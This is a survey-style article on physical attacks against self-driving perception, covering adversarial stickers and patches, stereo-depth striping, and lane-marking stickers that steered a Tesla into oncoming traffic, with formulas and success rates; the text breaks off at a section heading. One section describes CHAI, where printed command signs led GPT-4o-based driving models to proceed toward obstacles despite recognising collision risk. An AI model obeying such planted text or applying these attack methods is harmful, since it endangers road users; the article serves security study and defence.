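# Physical adversarial patches, projected phantoms and sensor spoofing against driving perception

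## How a car perceives the road and what an operational design domain describes

An attack on driving perception deliberately changes what a car's sensors receive so that its software produces false information about the road. The attacker does not need access to the car's computer. A sticker on a sign, a picture projected onto the road, or a laser pulse aimed at a sensor can be enough.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested whether stickers on a stop sign could make a neural network misclassify it. They fixed a smartphone to a car and filmed the sign while driving towards it along a straight stretch, from about 250 feet away and at no more than 20 miles per hour. They gave every tenth frame to a network that sorts pictures of road signs into 17 types. The network classified the clean sign correctly in every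 frame. They then added black and white stickers that looked like street art and filmed the approach again. A person would have seen a defaced stop sign, but the network classified it as "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the frames.

The team did not control the ambient light, so the two drives differed in more than the stickers. Still, the stickers caused the change in the reading. Manufacturers state where and when their systems should work using conditions such as road type, rainfall and brightness, and a description of the site in those terms would leave out the stickers.

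The experiment was limited because Eykholt and colleagues built the network themselves and knew everything inside it. They also cropped the sign out of each frame by hand, whereas a car has to find the sign first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection, using data that Eykholt's group had shared. A year later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) responded with new patterns that made YOLO v2, a widely used detector, miss the stop sign in 63.5% to 85.6% of frames, depending on the pattern and the setting.

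### From the sensor to the brake

Most driving software processes information in stages. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey, divides these stages into perception, planning and control. Perception turns raw measurements into a list of objects, signs and lanes. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct, so an early mistake can make the car brake wrongly.

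A camera records the light arriving from each direction as a flat image. It is cheap and captures the detail needed to read signs, lane paint and traffic lights, but it performs poorly in low light. It also does not measure distance. Software has to infer depth from one or more images, which is why it can mistake a flat picture of a pedestrian for a real person.

A lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and calculates the distance to each reflecting surface from the time the echo takes to return. Its output is a point cloud, a list of (x, y, z) positions around the car. The depth measurements are precise, but they depend on light arriving from outside the car, which an attacker can also send.

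Most automotive radars transmit a chirp, a radio signal of steadily changing frequency, and mix the echo with the outgoing signal. They use the difference between the two to compute the distance and relative speed of whatever reflected the signal, and they also measure its horizontal angle. Fog and rain affect radar little, but its picture of the scene is much coarser than a camera's or a lidar's.

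A detector takes a camera image and produces a set of detections, each with a box around the object, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. The software keeps a detection only if its score clears a threshold. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) bases one of its attacks on this rule. The attacker only needs to push the confidence in the box, or the probability of the label, below the threshold for the software to discard the sign.

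A car's perception system rarely relies on a single frame. Tracking links detections over time, so an object missed for a moment is retained from earlier frames. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, report that such tracking usually retains an object for under three seconds, but they found that production cars commonly retain a sign for longer, until the car has passed it or finished reacting to it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an attacker's pattern therefore has to work in most frames, if not all, as distance, angle and lighting change.

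Fusion combines the sensors. In early fusion the software merges raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image, and runs detection on the result. In late fusion each sensor has its own detector and the software matches the outputs. Khan and colleagues give a typical matching rule:

IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

Here b_L is the lidar's box, Proj projects it into the camera image, b_C is the camera's box, and IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If the overlap exceeds the threshold τ, the software treats the boxes as one object. A second sensor makes some attacks harder, but how much harder depends on the target and on what the software does when the sensors disagree. For example, a lidar can confirm that there is a metal plate beside the road, but that helps little if the attack changes what the camera reads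 on the plate.

A perception error may not affect how the car drives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences, give the example of misdetecting an object that is still too far away to trigger automatic emergency braking. Some designs replace the chain of stages with a single network that goes from images to steering. Shen and colleagues found few attacks on such designs, and most of the literature concerns the perception stage.

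### The operational design domain and the driver

A driving system's operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions it is designed to drive in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE International, the engineering association whose terms most of the industry uses. The conditions may include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a defined area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

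Each recorded property, such as rainfall, illuminance or lane width, is an ODD attribute. According to its scope note, iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* covers static and dynamic attributes and applies mainly to systems that drive without constant supervision.

The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, requires a manufacturer to identify the ODD before it can offer an automated system to the public. For permits without a safety driver, the operator itself identifies the conditions, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Waymo's first such permit allowed test cars to drive day and night on city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph limits, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

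According to guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should operate safely within the conditions its operational design domain describes, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by handing back to a human driver or stopping safely.

The level of automation determines whether a person is available to take over. SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define six levels in a joint document, which iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces in part. Level 0 has no driving automation. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature controls both. Levels 1 and 2 require a person to supervise throughout, and the sections below call them "driver assistance". A Level 3 system does all the driving within its ODD but may prompt a person to take over, and it keeps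 driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. Level 4 and 5 systems must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by themselves. Level 4 systems work only within a limited ODD, while Level 5 systems have no such limit. In driverless operation, nobody on board is responsible for driving or for being ready to take over.

The consequences of a misreading depend on whether the car has a driver. If a driver-assistance system misses a stop sign, an attentive driver can brake, but a driverless car has no driver to catch the mistake. Errors that would merely annoy a driver can also strand a driverless car. Shen and colleagues describe attacks in which a false obstacle or a permanent red light leaves the vehicle stuck and blocks the traffic behind it.

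The levels of driving automation exclude two of the attacks' targets. Automatic emergency braking is excluded because it intervenes only for a moment, and warning systems are excluded because they only inform the driver. Emergency braking can still stop a car for an object that is not there, and a supervising driver may have very little time to prevent it.

Under the taxonomy, the safety response called fallback begins when the system fails or the car leaves its ODD. A confident misreading of a stickered sign does not fit easily into either case, because the camera and software are working and the weather and road are the ones the engineers planned for. Some ODD statements require a well-maintained road (another of Standardland's examples specifies good lane markings), and a defaced sign may break this condition. But the car would then have to detect the defacement, and the software responsible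 for doing so may be the same software that misread the sign.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle forum approved rules in June 2026 that require an automated driving system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Such a driver would stop at the stickered sign, so the standard bears on this case. The regulation for countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals is still a draft. According to the depositary notice of the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

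### Four families of attack and the terms that describe them

Adversarial patches are stickers and posters printed with patterns that an attacker has optimised to change a network's output when they come into view. Altered lane markings are additions to the road surface that shift the lane the software calculates. Phantoms are projected or displayed images that have no depth but that the software treats as real objects, signs or lanes. Sensor spoofing sends the sensor a false physical signal, such as a laser pulse that a lidar records as an echo.

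Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, collect examples of all four. In one, a pattern resembling dirt on the road makes a lane-centring system steer left. In another, LEDs flicker without people nearby noticing, but leave stripes in the camera image because the camera reads it out row by row. The LED example shows that spoofing can target cameras as well as lidars.

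A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real sign or object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that is absent. The lidar equivalents are removal, in which the attacker deletes the points of a real object, and injection, in which the attacker adds points for a false one. The stickered stop sign combines hiding and appearing, because the network misses the stop sign and reports a speed limit sign in its place.

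There is also some dispute about what counts as an appearing attack. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people not see the target sign in the image, since otherwise the network has read a sign correctly. In its user study, 68% of participants saw a stop sign in the output of an older method that kept the word STOP, compared with 21% for the new method. This requirement makes sense for printed patterns but suits phantoms less well, because a projected stop sign may look like a stop sign to everyone and still be false.

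A white-box attacker knows the target's internal workings, including the network's parameters, a grey-box attacker knows part of them, and a black-box attacker knows none. Two-thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued were white-box and 9.3% were black-box. Eykholt and colleagues defended the white-box assumption by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy of a car's network. Wang and colleagues, writing seven years later about commercial sign recognition, knew of no general method for doing this. If they are right, the attacker of a real car usually depends on transfer, which means computing the pattern on an available network and hoping that it also works on the unknown one.

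An attack succeeds at the model level if a network produces a wrong output, and at the system level if the vehicle produces a wrong display, decision or movement. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces how errors spread from the model level to the system level. Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the works they surveyed had tested for system-level effects, and among works on camera object detection the figure was only 7.4%. They then simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the model-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. The percentage of frames in which an attack fools the detector is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of whether a car would run the sign.

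### What each kind of study can establish

An experiment on a network that researchers can inspect can show that an attack is possible. Researchers can also explain the failure by examining the scores and layers that produced it. The 2017 stop sign experiment, for example, showed that a few stickers can make a sign classifier fail from many distances and angles, but it did not establish whether any car on sale has the same weakness.

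Sensor measurements answer a narrower question, namely whether a false signal actually enters the camera or lidar and what it does to the data.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that signs made without knowledge of the car's software consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions. This is much stronger evidence of a practical problem than a result on a network that researchers built themselves, but it may not hold for other suppliers' systems or other software versions.

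Testing one car can't show whether the weakness is general, because some cars are vulnerable and others are not. Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four vehicle models, which they estimate to represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. Where the share is known, earlier tests on single cars covered at most 3.8%. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, but certain functions failed every time.

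In closed-loop tests, the driving system's outputs control the vehicle, so each decision changes what the sensors receive next. These tests can show whether a false detection leads to a collision or a missed stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative earlier attacks this way and found no system-level effect from any of them, although a redesigned attack was much more effective.

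Only reports from public roads can establish that these errors occur outside the laboratory, but they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. A report that a car braked for a picture on a billboard shows that the error happened on a real road, but may not show whether anyone intended it. A lack of reports is also weak evidence that errors are not happening, because a driver who notices a wrong speed limit on the dashboard and ignores it has little reason to tell anybody.

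## Experiments with printed patterns on networks that can be inspected

Networks that classify images can make gross mistakes on pictures that look ordinary to a person. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case. A network correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then labels it a gibbon with high confidence after computed noise too faint to notice is added.

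An attacker at the roadside can't edit the camera's image like this. Eykholt and colleagues describe the obstacles to altering the sign instead. The camera's distance and angle to the sign change continuously as the car approaches, and the attacker can't alter the background behind it. A camera may not register changes as faint as the noise on the panda, and a printer does not reproduce every colour accurately. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), uses visible stickers that pass for graffiti and handles the other obstacles with separate parts of one formula.

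### The RP2 formula

Let f_θ be the network with its parameters θ, and let δ be the change the attacker makes to the colour of each pixel. The attacker picks a target label y*, such as "Speed Limit 45". A loss function J measures how far the network's output is from that label, and it is small when the network assigns the label a high probability. The attacker searches for the δ that minimises

λ‖M_x · δ‖_p + NPS + E_{x_i ∼ X^V} [ J( f_θ(x_i + T_i(M_x · δ)), y* ) ]

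The most important term is E, the average loss over pictures x_i drawn from X^V, the range of pictures a camera might take of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues photographed real signs from many distances and angles and in different light, then made more variants on a computer by cropping the pictures at random, changing their brightness and warping them. T_i applies to the stickers whatever has happened to the sign in picture i, so a sign that appears rotated carries rotated stickers. Because the same δ is used for every picture, a pattern that fools the network from only some spots scores badly, and the search moves towards patterns that fool it throughout the approach.

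The mask M_x is a grid the size of the image, with ones where the attacker may put stickers and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying the pattern by it removes any change to the background. Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the position of the mask affected the result, so they first ran the optimisation with a mask covering the whole sign to find where the stickers should go. In this run they measured the size of the change with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. This norm favours solutions that alter a few places strongly, and those places show where the classifier is most sensitive. They then drew a graffiti-like mask over those places and ran the optimisation again with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

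The first term of the formula is that measure of size, weighted by λ. A larger λ gives a subtler pattern.

NPS is the non-printability score, which the team took from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. For each colour p̂ in the pattern, it multiplies the distances |p̂ − p'| to every colour p' the printer can produce, and it adds up these products. If p̂ exactly matches a printable colour, its product is zero. Colours far from anything printable add a large penalty.

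The attacker uses θ to calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the total, which is why RP2 needs a white-box target. They then adjust each pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat. To aim for a different misreading, the attacker only has to change y*.

### The lab and drive-by tests

Eykholt and colleagues trained two sign classifiers. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, labelled 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, labelled 95.7% correctly.

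In the lab test they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted a success only if the network gave the altered sign the target label and read the clean sign correctly from the same position. This rule excludes mistakes that the angle alone would have caused. The previous section describes the drive-by test.

| Altered sign | Network | Target label | Lab photographs | Drive-by frames |
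|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign covered by a poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-style lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | – |

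The much-quoted 100% for the abstract stickers therefore means that the attack succeeded in 15 photographs out of 15, some by narrow margins. From 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. The graffiti lettering failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign. When the attack on the right-turn sign missed its target class, the network still misread the sign as a yield or added-lane sign, which may matter just as much for driving.

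Sampling every fifteenth video frame instead of every tenth made no significant difference. The team skipped frames because they expected a car to classify only some of them and take a majority vote. They also tried the method on Inception-v3, a widely used network that they had not trained. One sticker made it label a microwave oven as a phone from nine of ten positions, so the weakness is not limited to the two small sign classifiers.

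### Classifiers and detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois based their objection on the hand-cropped pictures. They argued that neatly cropping signs and resizing them to a fixed square makes near and far signs almost identical, apart from sharpness, so the claim that the stickers work at many distances means less than it seems to. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely, so the stickers would reach the labelling stage shifted and rescaled. And the classifiers worked on squares of 32 by 32 pixels that were nearly all sign, while each prediction in the detector YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels and on the sign's surroundings.

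Lu and colleagues then ran standard versions of YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from Eykholt's group. Both detectors found every altered sign in the still pictures. In the videos, they found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the effect was too obvious to need a significance test.

The result is narrower than the title suggests, because Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers for their own classifiers. Running YOLO on the stickers tests whether they transfer to another network, not whether someone could compute a pattern for YOLO itself. Lu and colleagues were careful to claim only that nobody had yet shown such a pattern.

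They also asked why one pattern could fool an accurate classifier from two viewing angles and a range of distances. Such a classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary pictures, so the pictures that fool it must be rare. Their answer was that cropping had removed most of the variation. The E term in RP2 offers another possible explanation. It makes the optimiser search specifically for patterns that survive a change of view, and the optimiser may find such patterns even if they are rare.

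Eykholt and colleagues tested part of the objection in the published version of their paper by cropping the pictures at random while keeping most of the sign in view. Imprecise boxes weakened the attack but did not stop it. LISA-CNN still gave the target label in 70% of cases on average, and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. The figures for GTSRB-CNN were 60% and 100%.

To find a sign, a detector considers many overlapping boxes. A hiding attack fails if even one box is still labelled "stop sign", so the attacker's loss has to lower the stop-sign score in all of them at once. Eykholt's group rebuilt RP2 this way for the attack on YOLO v2 described earlier, and one of the attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing* also works by lowering the scores. ShapeShifter (2018), which Wiyatno and colleagues include among physical-world attacks, targeted Faster R-CNN, the detector against which the original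 stickers had been less effective.

Lu and colleagues were right that a pattern made for a classifier may not fool a detector. They also doubted that anyone could make a pattern that does fool a detector, but these attacks soon showed that it is possible when the attacker knows the detector's parameters.

### Patterns for detectors the attacker has not seen

Most later work tries to do without knowledge of the target network. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a patch on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested it on a third, SSD. Their loss multiplies the average confidence of the detections by a classification loss, and adds a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the pattern smooth enough to survive printing. During optimisation they blanked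 out random squares of the patch so that the effect would not depend on one small area.

They report mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds objects and places and labels the boxes around them. Any patch lowers the score a little by covering part of the object, so they also tested a plain grey patch. SSD scored 56.9 with the grey patch and 32.1 with the computed patch. An older type of patch computed on YOLOv5 alone lowered SSD's score to 37.5, so the older method already achieved a good part of the transfer. Knowing the target still helps a great deal, since the score fell to 21.0 when the team included SSD in the optimisation alongside YOLOv5.

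The patch is also universal, meaning that one pattern works on most inputs, whereas RP2's stickers are specific to one kind of sign. Zhu and colleagues computed their pattern on one photo collection and pasted it onto whatever objects appeared in two others. An attacker could in principle print it once and use it on different vehicles.

There is less evidence about driving than the title implies. The scores come from digital patches on general photo collections, and mAP averages over all object types, most of which have nothing to do with roads. The team also placed the patch on trucks in a driving simulator and printed it for indoor and outdoor scenes, but they give no success rate for these tests, only example pictures, which show that the printed patch sometimes worked.

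Defences are also hard to measure. A filter may stop every patch published so far and still fail against an attacker who includes the filter in the optimisation. Wiyatno and colleagues recount how often this happened with defences against faint digital noise. Attackers broke defensive distillation, then the leading defence, within a year. They also broke a group of defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018, shortly after the acceptance decisions. The defences in that group relied on gradient masking, which hides the direction in which to adjust each pixel but leaves the underlying mistakes in place, and attackers found ways around it.

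Unlike noise spread over the whole image, a patch covers only a limited area, which makes possible a defence that provably guarantees the right answer whatever the patch looks like. For instance, a designer can cover different parts of the image in turn and compare the network's answers, since at least one of the covers will hide the patch completely. The guarantee holds only for patches up to the size the designer assumed. It offers little help against the poster in the 2017 experiment, which covered the entire sign and left no clean part for the network to read.

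### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

Some printed patterns change how far away an object appears to be without making the car misidentify anything. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), black-and-white stripes can make a system that measures depth with two cameras place an obstacle much closer or farther away than it is.

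The two cameras sit side by side, so a given point appears at slightly different horizontal positions in their images. Software finds the same point in both images and measures the shift, the disparity d, in pixels. The distance is then

Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With f = 1000 px and B = 0.3 m, a disparity of 15 px puts the object 20 m away.

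The difficulty lies in finding the same point. Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, write C(x, d) for the cost of matching pixel x in the left image with pixel x − d in the right, which is low when the two look alike. The software picks the d with the lowest cost. If the surface has a pattern that repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

and several disparities fit almost equally well. Suppose the object 20 m away has stripes that repeat every 5 px in the image. A match that is off by one stripe gives a disparity of 20 px or 10 px, and therefore a distance of 15 m or 30 m.

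Driving closer does not necessarily resolve the ambiguity, because the stripe spacing and the disparity grow in proportion. At 40 m, the same object would have a true disparity of 7.5 px and stripes repeating every 2.5 px, so the false distances would be 30 m and 60 m, again three-quarters and one and a half times the true distance.

Other clues, such as the object's edges and surroundings, usually help the software choose correctly, and Xing and colleagues found that these can be enough. They inserted patches with plain repeating textures into street scenes and ran RAFT-Stereo, a network that estimates depth from image pairs. For a patch 7 m away, the network estimated 7.1 m. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements in one direction raised the estimate to 12.7 m, and gaps in both directions raised it to 14.1 m, about twice the true distance. The effect was weaker when the patch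 was close to the camera. They then optimised the texture and gaps together to produce a disparity of zero, which corresponds to an infinitely distant object. They report that the printed result also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

The University of Florida team, led by Sara Rampazzi and working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team will present the study at a security conference in November 2026, and the university's announcement gives no error sizes or success rates. The finding is hard to reconcile fully with Xing's weak result for plain repeated patterns,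 but the patterns, their size and the depth software may all have differed.

A car may brake unnecessarily if it underestimates the distance to an obstacle, or too late if it overestimates the distance.

Rampazzi stresses that the error can occur without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects can also cause it. This makes it partly an ordinary safety problem that a manufacturer could look for in its own recordings. An ODD attribute might record that a road has fences, but probably not how regularly the bars repeat in the image, which is what the mismatch depends on.

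Her team also developed two defences. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong match. For AI models, the team changed how the models respond to such patterns. Both defences address the cause instead of adding examples of bad patterns to the training data. This approach is sensible when the number of possible patterns is endless, but we can't judge how well the defences work without published figures.

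*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested existing attacks on nine stereo networks under realistic constraints and found that they transferred poorly from one network to another. It proposes searching among structured visual patterns instead of adjusting single pixels, because these patterns exploit assumptions that all stereo matching shares. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) covered a whole vehicle with a computed texture that makes stereo networks blend the vehicle into its surroundings.

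### Written commands and vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers hope that such models will handle rare situations by general reasoning. The models can also read text in camera images, so an attacker can give them input by placing words in the scene.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with signs that carry plain instructions. Their main driving target was DriveLM, a research system that gives a model six camera images, asks it a series of questions about the scene and gets a high-level action such as braking. The attacker wants the model to choose a particular action instead, such as driving on while pedestrians cross.

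Holding up a sign with a command on it often fails. In one scene DriveLM ignored a sign with the word "Proceed" and correctly stopped, but obeyed the same word in different colours. Burbano and colleagues therefore optimise the wording and the appearance together. They look for the sign π that maximises

Σ_i 𝟙[ f(p, g(I_i; π)) = y_i^t ]

Here I_i is one of the attacker's sample images, g pastes the sign into it, p is the text prompt that the driving system gives the model, and y_i^t is the action the attacker wants. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the model outputs that action and 0 otherwise.

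There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so the search has two stages. In the first, a separate language model proposes short commands. The program pastes each one into the sample images in plain, high-contrast colours, prompts the target model for an action, and feeds the result back to the language model to improve its next suggestion. This stage produces about ten phrases. The second stage searches over phrases and colours together. The program samples many combinations, keeps those that worked best, samples more heavily from similar ones, and repeats until the samples concentrate on a few strong designs.

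This is a black-box attack, because the attacker needs only the model's answers, not its parameters. But Burbano and colleagues assume the attacker can query the model freely beforehand and knows the driving system's prompt. For a commercial product, that access and the prompt may both be hard to obtain.

They used two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL2.5. On the images used in the search, the DriveLM attack succeeded 81.8% of the time with GPT-4o and 54.7% with InternVL. They then tried the finished signs on new images and on a small robot car in the laboratory. A second robot stood in front of the car, so the right answer was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to go on. The table gives the share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's command.

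| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, new images | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

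Even without the sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time on the new DriveLM images. The sign added only about 18 percentage points, and the results varied widely. For GPT-4o, nearly the whole effect comes from the sign. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to attack in this way, unless its developers also train it to resist such text.

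The wording and colour of a sign both affect how often the attack succeeds. In a separate comparison with GPT-4o on DriveLM, good phrases in plain colours succeeded 66% of the time, randomly chosen phrases in optimised colours 58%, and good phrases in optimised colours 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand the instructions.

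This attack differs from the other printed attacks because the perception can be fully correct. In the robot test, GPT-4o described the obstacle, noted that driving forward could cause a collision, read the sign accurately and then told the car to proceed. The attack fits neither the "hiding" nor the "appearing" category. The mistake is letting a stranger's sign direct the car, and a more accurate detector would not prevent it.

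The Decoder covered the study in *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, whose full headline also claims that the sign can steer the car towards pedestrians. In the DriveLM test, the model chose actions for stored images, and no car moved. In the robot test, the team photographed the scene with the robot's camera and recorded the model's command. The only closed-loop test used a simulated drone, which landed on the unsafe one of two roofs in 92% of runs.

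The results also provide little evidence about cars now on sale. Burbano and colleagues did not test a production car, and they used both models, which date from 2024, as supplied, without training them for driving. Even if a manufacturer uses a vision-language model, the attack works only if the model's text output decides what the car does and no separate emergency braking or collision check can overrule it. The study is better read as a warning about this design, which some developers are considering.

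The obvious remedies have drawbacks. A car could ignore all text that isn't on an official sign, but then it couldn't follow a handwritten board used by someone directing traffic around an accident. It could accept instructions only from authenticated sources, but Burbano and colleagues point out that a public street has no fixed list of people entitled to give them. They suggest filtering text in the image and suspicious commands in the output, training the models further, and extending the provable patch defences, but leave testing all of these to later work.

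### Open networks and closed cars

Each of these experiments depends on information that a production car does not provide. RP2 needs the network's parameters, transferable patches need open detectors that are similar enough to the target, and CHAI needs many outputs from the target model. A researcher without access to a commercial car's internal systems may only see a speed-limit symbol on the dashboard or feel the brakes come on. If an attack fails, they can't tell whether the detector was never fooled, the tracker discarded a brief error, or a map supplied the right speed limit. If it succeeds, they can't tell which part of the system was responsible.

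Eykholt and colleagues trained their classifiers on public sign collections, whereas manufacturers train on recordings that outsiders can't inspect and that may include many defaced signs. Training on such signs could make commercial networks more robust to stickers, but experiments on open networks can't show by how much.

Success rates per frame are especially hard to carry over to a car, because their meaning depends on how the car combines readings from different frames. If a network misreads a stop sign in 84.8% of frames, the attack would succeed nearly every time under the majority vote that Eykholt and colleagues expected. If the car instead remembers a stop sign after a single correct reading, the attack succeeds only when the network misreads every frame. For 20 frames with independent errors, the chance of that would be 0.848^20, or about 4%. Errors in neighbouring frames are not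 independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, but the same stickers and network can still be dangerous under one rule and mostly harmless under the other.

Experiments on open networks cannot show what share of cars on the road is vulnerable, and most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars had no effect. Patterns on the road surface, which target lane keeping instead of sign recognition, have been more successful against production systems.

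## Lane-marking attacks on production lane-keeping systems

Lane keeping, or lane centring, is a driver-assistance feature that steers the car to hold it in the middle of its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, describe the usual design. The software crops the camera image to the stretch of road ahead. A network marks points along the left and right lane lines, and the software fits a smooth curve through each set of points. It then averages the two curves to get the path the car should follow:

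ρ(d) = ½ (left(d) + right(d))

Here d is the distance ahead of the car, left(d) and right(d) are the sideways positions of the two lines at that distance, and ρ(d) is the sideways position of the path. If an attacker shifts only one detected line by a metre, the path moves by half a metre. A controller chooses the steering angle that best follows the path, given the car's motion and physical limits, and sends it to the steering system.

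Lane-keeping systems limit how quickly the steering angle can change. In Sato's experiments the limit was 0.25 degrees per control step, with 100 steps a second, so the angle could change by at most 1.25 degrees between camera frames. At 45 mph, fooling the network in a single frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres, so an attacker has to fool it in many consecutive frames to push the car out of its lane.

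Each change of steering changes the next camera image. If the detected lane bends right, the car turns right, and the next frame shows more of the right side of the road. In normal driving this feedback corrects errors, because when the car drifts left, the system detects the lane to its right and steers back. When the detected lane is false, the same correction steers the car out of the real lane.

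### Stickers in front of a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) covers a Tesla Model S with Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had root access to the car's Autopilot computer, which gave them full control of it. They could replace the camera image with their own and read the lane network's output, although they treated the network itself as a black box. They needed this access for the research, but an attacker would not need it to put stickers on a road. The report also describes steering the car with a gamepad, which did require root access. Tesla replied that it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad attack before the lab reported it.

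The researchers first tried to make a real lane line disappear. On stored camera images, both heavy noise over the line and patches around it hid the line from the network, but weaker noise barely affected detection. They then put patches around a line on a real road, and the line vanished from the car's display. This was the smallest change they made, but they judged that a driver would still notice it. They concluded that the lane detection was robust against hiding attacks, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

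A network trained to recognise damaged lines might also accept marks that aren't lines, so the researchers tried an appearing attack, which makes the network detect a lane that isn't there. They added three tiny squares to a camera image, and the network detected a lane with high confidence. For the road test, they put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. The car, steering itself, followed the stickers across. On the far side, it mistook the line separating the two directions of traffic for the right-hand edge of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

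The three-square result therefore came from an image, while the wrong turn happened on the road. For the road test, the report does not state the number of stickers, attempts or failures. Accounts differ on how visible the stickers were. Keen Lab calls them inconspicuous, whereas Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, an early short version of their work, describe "a line of big white dots".

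Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's response alongside the findings. Tesla did not dispute what the car had done, but called the case "not a real-world concern" because the researchers had altered the car's surroundings and because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. The South China Morning Post quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing "Solid work by Keen, as usual."

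### Searching for marks that the car reads as a lane

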